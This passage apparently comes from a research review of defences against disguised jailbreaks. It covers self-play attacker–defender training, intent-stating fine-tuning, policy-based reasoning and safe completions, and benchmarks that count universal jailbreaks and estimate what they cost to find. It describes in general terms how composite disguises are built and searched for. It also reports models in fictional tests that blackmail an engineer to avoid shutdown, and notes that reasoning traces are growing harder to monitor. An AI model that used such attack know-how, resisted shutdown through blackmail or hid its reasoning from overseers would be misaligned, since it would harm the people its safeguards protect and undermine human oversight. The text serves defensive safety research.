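*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026) raised two objections to Self-RedTeam. The first is that the theorem does not guarantee a useful model. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 against any attacker. If the attacker sends only requests for which no answer earns more than 0, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this pair is an equilibrium. An ideal defender that refuses only what it should can also be part of an equilibrium, and the theorem applies equally to both.

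This is correct about the theorem, but the training game has different rewards. In training, refusing a harmless request lowers the defender's reward, and a quarter of the requests are harmless ones that arrive unchanged, so always refusing is a poor strategy. In La Malfa and colleagues' own tests, the Self-RedTeam models answered more than 99% of disguised harmless requests.

The second objection concerns the shared weights. When one model π plays both roles, each update follows:

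r · [ ∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack) ]

If the defence succeeds, r is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. If it fails, the update does the reverse. Both changes act on the same weights, so a step that improves the defender also changes the attacker. To a first approximation, a defender step of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by:

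η · ∇J_attacker · ∇J_defender

J is each role's expected reward. La Malfa and colleagues argue that training the two roles changes the weights in conflicting directions until the model reaches "self-consistency", where its attacks no longer seriously test its defences.

The algebra shows that interference is possible, but not that the attacker must get weaker, because the product of the two gradients can be positive or negative. The analysis also leaves out the instructions that assign the model its role, and the same weights can produce quite different behaviour under different instructions.

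La Malfa and colleagues developed Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and trains one small add-on as the attacker and another as the defender. They tested this attacker and Self-RedTeam's against the original Qwen models, using 100 harmful requests. Against the 3-billion-parameter model, the Anchored Bipolicy attacker succeeded on 35% of the requests and Self-RedTeam's on 18%. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 24% and 9%.

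The stronger attackers did not consistently produce stronger defenders. WildJailbreak composites succeeded on 72.1% of requests against the smallest model after separate training, compared with 88.5% after Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam did better on the larger models, where the rates were 72.6% compared with 75.6% for separate training at 7 billion parameters, and 66.1% compared with 70.6% at 14 billion. The methods also train different numbers of weights, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of sharing weights. La Malfa and colleagues are probably right that sharing weakens the attacker, but Self-RedTeam's defenders improved against attacks they had not generated, so they had not merely learned to be consistent with themselves.

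### Separate attackers

AdvGame, a method from Meta, trains two full models, an attacker and a defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the game between them should not be zero-sum. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender nothing about harm. AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful.

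The judge in AdvGame compares two answers and picks the better, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them one at a time. For each pair, the defender minimizes:

−log σ( β · log [ π(better) · π₀(worse) / ( π₀(better) · π(worse) ) ] )

Here π is the defender, π₀ is the model it started from, and σ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the defender raises the odds of the better answer over the worse one, compared with the starting model. The attacker learns the same way from pairs of rewritten requests.

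AdvGame has a single equilibrium, but that equilibrium does not rule out unsafe answers. The ideal defender gives an answer y the probability:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

R is the reward implied by the judge's choices, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. If a safe answer earned 1 more than an unsafe one, the odds of the unsafe answer would fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but not to zero. The formula also assumes that the defender knows the original request. The hard part for a real defender is working out that request from the disguised text.

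On Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak composites from 69.6% to 8.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B it cut the rate from 58.6% to 6.4%, but refusals of disguised harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 30.1%. Paulus and colleagues think refusals rose because the Llama attacker was too weak to produce enough harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. They suggest adding such requests to the training data, much as WildJailbreak does.

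MAGIC also uses two models, but freezes each one while training the other. Aligned models often refuse to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with written reasoning for each. They then rewarded it for beating the current defender. In Self-RedTeam, the defender can be penalized for refusing a harmful request if the disguise fools the judge. MAGIC avoids this by having the judge assess refusals against the original request.

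During the game, the attacker began to combine techniques in ways that were not among its starting examples, such as role play with translation. Wen and colleagues show this through individual cases and do not report how often it happened. The cases are evidence that reinforcement learning can combine known techniques in new ways, which a fixed collection cannot do. La Malfa and colleagues mention another 2026 method, TriPlay-RL, which adds an evaluator as a third role to stabilize training.

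### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

If these methods work because the attacker keeps training, freezing it should make the defender less robust. The three teams that tested this got different results.

Composites succeeded on 37.2% of requests against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam, compared with 50.5% when Liu and colleagues trained only the defender on fixed data. But the fixed data appear to have been undisguised requests, so the difference may show the benefit of training on any disguises, whether or not the attacker adapts.

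Paulus and colleagues ran a closer comparison, using an attacker that had learned the required format but did not improve after that. Composites then succeeded on 16.6% of requests with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 8.5% for the full method. Other design choices mattered more. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time, even though the rewards during training looked better, and 49.5% when the models generated text with their newest weights instead of a running average of recent ones.

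MAGIC gave the opposite result on robustness. Composites succeeded on 12.7% of requests when the defender trained against a frozen attacker, and on 19.8% when the attacker learned too. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker refused 8.4% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 3.2% for the one trained against the learning attacker. When Wen and colleagues removed the attacker, composites again succeeded on 12.7% of requests, but the defender refused half of the disguised harmless ones. In MAGIC, then, training against an attacker mainly helped the defender recognize which disguised requests it could safely answer.

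A comparison with latent adversarial training, which needs no attacker model, supports the same conclusion. Paulus and colleagues compared a released Llama 3 8B model trained with that method to their own AdvGame model, a Llama 3.1 8B. Composites succeeded on 5.8% and 6.4% of requests, and the models refused 32.0% and 30.1% of disguised harmless requests. AdvGame's model scored 41.0 on a test of general helpfulness, compared with 20.7 for the other model. But on a set of well-known persona jailbreaks, AdvGame's model failed 42% of the time, while the other model never failed.

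Comparisons with a rival method depend heavily on how well researchers tuned it. Liu and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 99.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, while the released model that Paulus and colleagues tested refused 38%.

### What carries over to unseen composites

The table shows each team's own results, in per cent, before and after training. A dash means the team's main results do not include that test.

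| Method | Model | WildJailbreak composites that succeed | Rewording attacks that succeed | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 0.8 → 2.1 |
| Anchored Bipolicy | Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7 → 75.6 | – | 0.8 → 1.2 |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 → 8.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 0.0 → 5.6 |
| MAGIC | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 → 19.8 | 44.4 → 25.3 | 0.8 → 3.2 |
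| Self-RedTeam | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | – | 1.6 → 6.4 |
| AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 6.4 | 42.5 → 9.1 | 1.2 → 30.1 |
| MAGIC | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 → 14.7 | – | 0.8 → 3.2 |

The changes within a row are more reliable than the differences between rows. All four teams measured how often composites succeed against Qwen2.5 7B after Self-RedTeam training, and they got 41%, 44%, 49% and 73%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in their automated judges and test settings.

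Even so, every method made the models more resistant to composites that were not in its training data. This is better evidence of generalization than the original WildJailbreak result, because these models were trained on disguises from a different source. It also fits the idea that natural-language disguises share a mechanism. However, the test was not fully separate from training, because Paulus and colleagues used a few hundred of WildJailbreak's disguised requests to monitor training.

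Protection was much weaker against some other attacks. After MAGIC training, an automated attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 54.7% of requests against Qwen2.5 7B, down from 75.0%. A multi-turn attack, X-Teaming, succeeded on 85.4% when allowed ten strategies per request, down from 94.9%. X-Teaming also succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests against the Qwen models trained with Self-RedTeam.

X-Teaming uses GPT-4o to plan its attacks, whereas the attackers in training were about as capable as the defenders. Its success may therefore reflect the stronger planner, the extra turns or both. Wen and colleagues say their game reached an equilibrium, because it settled down as the attacker ran out of ways to improve. But the theorem's equilibrium requires that no possible request would work. AutoDAN-Turbo still found many that did, so the game had reached only the limit of what its own attacker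 could find.

The disguises an attacker writes during training may also limit what the defender learns to resist. AdvGame keeps its attacker close to ordinary readable text by design. After training, rewording attacks succeeded on less than 10% of requests, while attacks with meaningless suffixes succeeded on about 25%. MAGIC showed the reverse, with success rates of 11.3% for suffixes and 25.3% for rewording, so defenders do not always do best against the attacks that most resemble their training. None of the main results reports encodings as a separate class, or attacks that combine an encoding with several natural-language techniques. If encodings work through their own mechanism, a low attack success rate on WildJailbreak is little evidence that a defender resists them.

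All the trained models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Within the Qwen family, Self-RedTeam reduced the success of composites by 38% at 3 billion parameters, 43% at 7 billion and 50% at 14 billion, relative to the original models. MAGIC's reduction also grew, from 72% at 7 billion to 87% at 14 billion. Larger models may benefit more from this training, but a frontier defender would also need an attacker that can challenge it. The conference summary of *MAGIC* recommends that safety tests include attacks that adapt as well as fixed cases.

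## Experiments that train models to reason about intent and rules

A model trained on attacks, whether people collected them or another model wrote them, learns mainly from the disguises in its training data. The alternative is to teach it to work out what a request is for, and which rule applies, before it answers. When the bookshop customer asks for the detective's diary entry as a piece of fiction, an assistant that first considers what the entry would contain should notice that it names the murderer. The same reasoning should work on disguises missing from its training data. The experiments support this only in part, because a model can reason at length and still misread the request.

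### Stating the intent before answering

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tuned models to write down the purpose of a request before answering it. They call the method Intent-FT. They started with 100 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, each paired with the plain request behind it, and prepared the training data in three steps:

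1. A teacher model receives both versions and explains how the disguised request amounts to the plain one.
2. The teacher continues from that explanation with a safe answer.
3. The target model trains on the disguised request alone, with the explanation and the safe answer as the text to imitate.

The teacher uses the plain request to reach its explanation, and the target model has to learn to reach the same explanation without it. Yeo and colleagues added 500 harmless requests, each with a statement of intent and a normal answer, so that the model would state the intent of every request. The statements describe what the user wants but don't label the request safe or unsafe, because a wrong label could directly cause a mistaken refusal.

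They tested three models on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10. The table shows success rates in per cent for four attacks: an attacker model that rewords each request up to 45 times, a fixed template of nested fiction, a template with an optimized suffix, and a prefilled opening for the answer. "Prompted" refers to Intention Analysis, an earlier defence that asks a model to identify the intent behind a request without training it to do so.

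| Model | Defence | Rewording | Nested fiction | Template with suffix | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 88 | 49 | 90 | 41 |
| | Prompted | 32 | 0 | 17 | 10 |
| | Intent-FT | 19 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 99 | 63 | 99 | 56 |
| | Prompted | 89 | 0 | 92 | 36 |
| | Intent-FT | 22 | 6 | 49 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 98 | 86 | 63 | – |
| | Prompted | 60 | 0 | 48 | – |
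| | Intent-FT | 40 | 0 | 0 | – |

Without training, asking the models to identify a request's intent stopped the fixed fiction template on all three, but it had little effect on rewording or suffixes on Qwen. Untrained models often described a disguised request as innocent and then answered it in the tone the disguise called for. Training made them much more reliable at identifying intent, and on Llama, 60 harmful examples were enough for a strong defence.

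Counting only maximally harmful answers as successful attacks misses some partial failures. After Intent-FT, rewording got a maximally harmful answer from GPT-4.1 mini on 40% of requests, but the average harmfulness score across all requests was 6.5, so the other answers must have averaged about 4. Yeo and colleagues also left out encodings and several other attacks because these worked less than half the time on undefended models. Their results therefore do not show whether a model can state the intent of a request it must first decode.

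It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the statements of intent. In the same tests, rewording succeeded on at least 96% of requests against every model given ordinary safety fine-tuning. But that training used only plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak had already shown how much disguised examples help. In a closer comparison, Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained Llama model on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful examples, with and without the statements. The version trained with the statements resisted rewording much better and refused fewer harmless requests. This suggests that the statements caused the improvement, if both versions were trained on the same disguised requests, but it is unclear from the description whether they were.

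Another test separates recognizing harm from refusing it. Yeo and colleagues took rewordings that had fully succeeded against the original models and gave those models a statement of intent written by an Intent-FT model. GPT-4.1 mini then resisted almost all of the attacks and Llama resisted many, but the statements helped Qwen much less. A simple breakdown shows why the same help can have such different effects:

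P(harmful answer) = P(missed) × a + P(noticed) × b

Here a is the chance that the model answers when it misses the harm, and b is the chance that it answers when it notices the harm. Suppose a model misses the harm in 40% of disguised requests and answers all of those. If b is 10%, it gives harmful answers to 46% of requests, and perfect recognition would cut that to 10%. If b is 50%, perfect recognition would only cut the rate from 70% to 50%. Yeo and colleagues suspect that Qwen started with weaker safety training, which would mean a higher b. Their explanation is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

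Intent-FT did little damage to the models' performance on the usual measures. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of XSTest's harmless requests after the training. In one of these requests, the user asks how to "smash" an exam. The Intent-FT model took this to mean doing well, while models with other defences refused or suspected cheating. Changes in accuracy on three reasoning tests ranged from a drop of 4.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.9.

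However, XSTest's requests are mostly plain, and every disguised request in the main training set was harmful. The WildJailbreak researchers trained on disguised harmless requests, but Yeo and colleagues did not, nor did they measure how often their models refused such requests. The models may therefore have learned to report a bad intent whenever a request has a fictional frame.

### Reasoning from written rules

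OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it to train its o1 and o3 reasoning models. As in Intent-FT, a model writes the training data with help that the finished model will not have, in this case a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has its own policy. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the policy, with an instruction to consult the policy. It decides whether to comply and writes out its reasoning and answer. A judge model with access to the policy discards unsafe answers.

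The target model then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to learn both the rules and how to apply them. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards based on whether the model refused correctly. InstructGPT, by contrast, learned what people wanted from their rankings of its answers. A model that has learned the policy can, in principle, apply it to a request unlike any in its training.

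A model that reasons about a policy must still recognize when the policy applies. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3 received two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics that asked for the same details, one worded more neutrally than the other. For the neutral version, o3 reasoned that the user wanted some technical calculations and answered in full. For the other, it recalled the rule against helping people use weapons and refused. The change in wording kept o3 from considering a rule it could otherwise apply. This is one chosen example, so it shows that reasoning about rules can fail at this first step, but not how often it does.

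Some unsafe behaviour may also originate before this training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model, and uses that attribution to make their reasoning safer at inference time.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information for a model to infer the intent, however much it reasons. A worried car owner and a car thief could send exactly the same question about how thieves break into cars. A model that can only comply or refuse has to treat them alike, so it either refuses the owner or helps the thief.

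OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use safe completions. Besides complying fully or refusing, the model can answer in general terms and leave out details that would make a crime easier. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match, so that the test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy allows a broad overview of well-known car theft methods but not a working procedure.

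The first stage of training follows deliberative alignment, except that the model chooses among a full answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for each answer is:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score, which is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe violation. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn it directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives. With invented scores for the question about car theft, the reward works like this:

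| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working procedure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low. But multiplying the scores has a weakness. As the last row shows, a minor violation can raise the product if it makes the answer more helpful. Whether this happens in practice depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

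Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor. A reward that tolerates small violations could produce that pattern.

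The gains were larger between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. These two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so safe-completion training may account for only part of the improvement.

The remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they measure how harmful a failure is likely to be but not how often one occurs, and residual risk depends on both.

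Human reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion model than from the refusal-trained one.

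Judging the answer should help against disguises, because a disguise usually changes the request much more than it changes the answer the attacker needs. A diary entry that names the murderer gives away the ending, whatever the customer said to get it. An assistant trained this way could write the entry without the name, which would also serve a customer who really was doing a writing exercise. The approach is weaker when the answer itself is encoded, or when an attacker splits a task into parts that are harmless on their own.

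Intent still matters under the policy. If a user openly says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give anyone else. A user who hides that wish can still get the general information, but should not get the dangerous details.

Yuan and colleagues did not report how well this works against composite attacks or adaptive attackers. Their prompts came from ordinary traffic, which probably contains some jailbreaks but few from people who persistently search for weaknesses. The model also has to recognize dangerous details as it writes them, and disguising them as fiction or part of a computer program could interfere with that too.

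Some later work still separates answering from refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the model towards refusals that include an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes refusals more useful, but it does not help when the model fails to recognise a disguised request as one to refuse.

### Ethical training that carries over

Rules and statements of intent still have to generalize to new situations. The most encouraging evidence that ethical training generalizes comes from research on a problem other than disguised requests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model can reach a goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

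Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaves well lowered its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best result, compared with 85 million tokens for the larger set of dilemmas, even though the assistant in them never has to act. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's written statement of values, and without that revision the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

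The model trained on advice also did better than the others in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

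Training on texts without example conversations also helped. In one set of experiments, training on documents about Claude's values, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments measured disguised requests. In the dilemmas, the ethical problem is obvious and the model has to decide what to do about it, whereas a disguised request hides the problem. Learning why some actions are wrong could make a model less likely to help once it notices the harm, but it may do little to make the model notice harm that is disguised.

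Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak, and object only when the failure is a sign of something broader. Whether weakness to disguises is narrow or broad remains in dispute. Although a single template is a narrow problem, the ability to keep building new composites is a broader one.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less hopeful view from the same company. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training barely generalized. Their experiments mostly used smaller Claude models, and they say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Lindsey is judging alignment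 training in general and does not measure refusals, so his view does not settle how well training against disguises generalizes. It is still a good reason not to assume that training that works against blackmail will also work against disguised requests.

Direct training can sometimes improve behavior beyond the tests it was designed around, too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improve scores on public safety benchmarks. The search targeted ten kinds of failure, and the paper lists compliance with jailbreaks among the problems that such benchmarks measure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held out from the search, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a second jailbreak benchmark may share many techniques with those used in the search,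 so better scores on it may not show robustness to new disguises.

### Whether more thinking time helps

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice what a request is for. It can consider what the answer would contain, recall a rule and correct a first impression. It can also decode a request it would not otherwise have understood, which helps the attacker unless the model then recognizes the harm.

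Of the experiments here, Intention Analysis comes closest to testing extra thinking without extra training, because it makes an ordinary model consider the intent of a request in a separate step before answering. It cut the success rate of the template with a suffix from 90% to 17% on Llama, but it barely helped on Qwen, where the rate fell from 99% to 92%. The defence also reminds the model of its safety rules, so the added thinking may not account for all of Llama's improvement.

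Training a model to write out its reasoning does not guarantee much benefit either, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with Llama and Gemma. More reasoning would not fix the late collapse of refusal that Yin and colleagues found in some reasoning models. It also might not have helped o3 with the neutral question about pyrotechnics, because once o3 had classed the question as a calculation, it could have spent any extra time on getting the numbers right.

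Longer reasoning therefore seems to help when the model has learned to question its first reading of a request. Intent-FT directly trains models to do this, and the statements of intent they write can be short. None of these experiments varied how long the same model reasoned about the same disguised requests, so they cannot show how much protection extra reasoning time adds or whether the benefit levels off.

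Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model works out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings complicate any defence that relies on a model stating the intent of a request, though they are not specifically about disguised requests. The model could write down a harmless purpose and base its answer on something else, or recognize the harm without mentioning it. A developer would have to look at the model's activations as well as its written reasoning to detect either problem.

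## Benchmarks of released models under combined disguises and repeated attempts

Most of the training experiments used small open models, but outsiders can attack the leading models after release and count how many attacks succeed. In 2026 their counts ranged from hundreds of reusable jailbreaks on one model to none on another. The range is partly due to differences between the models and partly due to which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts they allowed and how they judged the answers.

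### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is the most direct test of composite attacks on leading models. In summer 2026, Timm and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Of their 67 attack techniques, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Each composite attack combines one technique that carries the request with a selection of supporting ones, and adds at most one transformation and one follow-up.

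There are more than 100 million valid composites, so Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, built another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. Within each set, the 23 request-carrying techniques appear about equally often.

The testers wrapped these composites around 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests seek technical information that is dangerous in itself, and the other half state a harmful aim openly. The testers also asked the four models to classify the plain requests, counting a blocked classification as "harmful". Only one model classified any request as harmless, and it did so just once. The test therefore measures whether the models still refuse when requests they can classify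 as harmful are disguised.

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as composites that work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. In the bookshop, a wording that reveals the ending of one novel would be an ordinary jailbreak. It would be universal if it worked for three quarters of the crime shelf with only the title changed. Running every composite on every request would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so the testers used three stages:

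1. Try all 1,500 composites on eight requests per domain, and keep a composite for a given model and domain if it works on at least four.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests in that domain, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining composites on all 72 requests in the domain, and count those that work on at least 75%.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
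|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random composites | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert composites | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

A composite counts once in this table, even if it is universal in several domains. On Grok, 77% of the expert's composites were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 46% were, compared with 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random composites, but more efficiently. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the average success rates of random and expert composites had a rank correlation of 0.93. Expert composites were also more likely to work in three or more domains, whereas most successful random ones worked in only one.

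Some techniques raised success rates in every domain on both models, while others raised them only in some domains. This fits studies of model internals, in which some disguises share a mechanism and others do not.

Newer versions were not always safer. Ten of the expert's composites were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues accessed all the models through their developers' services, so these results reflect whole systems, including any filters, and not just training.

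### What finding nothing can show

The random search allows a rough estimate of how many universal jailbreaks the two strongest models could still have. Let q be the chance that a randomly drawn composite is universal. The chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − q)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If q were above about 0.3%, a search of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing, so the result puts q below that level with 95% confidence. But up to 300,000 of the 100 million composites could still succeed, and an attacker needs only one.

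That last step is only an illustration, because the draws were not uniform over the whole space. Each request-carrying technique got about the same number of draws, regardless of how many others it fits with. The 0.3% limit is therefore on the chance that one more draw by the same procedure would work, and the share of all composites that work could be higher or lower. The limit is also much looser for any single technique, since each of the 23 got about 43 random draws, and 43 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 7%.

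The expert's failures are also evidence about q, but they can't set a strict statistical limit because the expert did not choose composites at random. The expert's composites were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. If q were 0.3% on Claude Fable 5 and the expert had the same advantage there, about 18 to 38 of the 500 expert composites should have been universal. None were, which suggests that q is well below 0.3%. This argument assumes that techniques that worked on other models also have an advantage on the strongest ones, which may not hold because the developers of the strongest models are the most likely to have trained against well-known techniques.

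A count of zero universal jailbreaks also leaves out partial successes. A composite that works on half of the requests in a domain is not universal, but it may be enough for someone who wants the answer to one particular request. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accordingly describes the result as a floor and not a certificate of safety.

### How FAR.AI estimated the cost of an attack

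The $58 and $278 in the table are averages. FAR.AI divided the money it spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker could stop after the first success, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests composites one at a time:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per composite × composites tried × redundancy

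This attacker first tests each composite on 8 requests, then tests it on 95 more if it works on at least 4. If 5% of composites pass the first test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13, attempts per composite, compared with 103 for an attacker who tests every composite in full. The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successful composites are near-copies of each other, because a single weakness is harder to find by chance than several separate ones.

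By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102–$206 on Grok and $307–$581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found none on any of the four models. Without the screening step, the costs rise to $719–$954 on Grok and $1,900–$6,200 on Gemini.

For cyberattacks on Grok, the announcement puts the cost at $24, compared with $206 for the attacker who screens and $954 for the one who does not. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini, and Gemini cheaper than the other two, under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

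The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models mainly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. If q is at most 0.3%, an attacker drawing composites in the same way needs at least about 330 on average, which sets the lower limit on cost. If FAR.AI had searched twice as long and still found nothing, that limit would have roughly doubled. The limit is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less, and it does not apply to an attacker with a smarter search method.

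### Comparing plain and disguised requests

The MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how much a disguise changes a model's behaviour. It uses published attacks and does not search for new combinations of them. The main measure is the resilience gap:

gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to disguised requests

Across the eight open-weight models, the rise in unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% amounts to a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

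That average combines models with very different gaps. The three smaller ones (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen2.5 7B) had a mean gap of about 21 points, which means the five larger ones averaged about zero. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. One attack used a version of Qwen2.5 7B to write its prompts, which may have made that model look slightly worse than it is.

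A model can show a negative gap without being robust. It may have refused because it recognized the style of a jailbreak, or it may have failed to understand the disguised request. The automated judge may also have failed to decode a harmful answer and marked it as safe. Maple and colleagues' results do not show which of these explanations apply.

Giving the models harmless requests in the same disguises would help. Refusals would suggest over-refusal, while muddled answers would suggest that the models failed to read the disguise.

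The disguises also reduced the differences in the rate of unsafe answers between kinds of harm. For plain requests, the rate ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. For disguised requests, the rates for all eleven categories were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate for indiscriminate weapons rose from 3.65% to 17.85%, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly. A category's low rate on plain requests is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on disguised ones.

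The rates would probably differ for a random sample of requests, because MLCommons's selection favoured requests that most models refuse but that can still draw harmful answers. It started with about 12,000 requests and kept those to which at least two of twelve models gave an unsafe answer. It then ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of the top 75 in each category. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark and has since fallen to 7.57, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed, so the fall does not show that models have improved.

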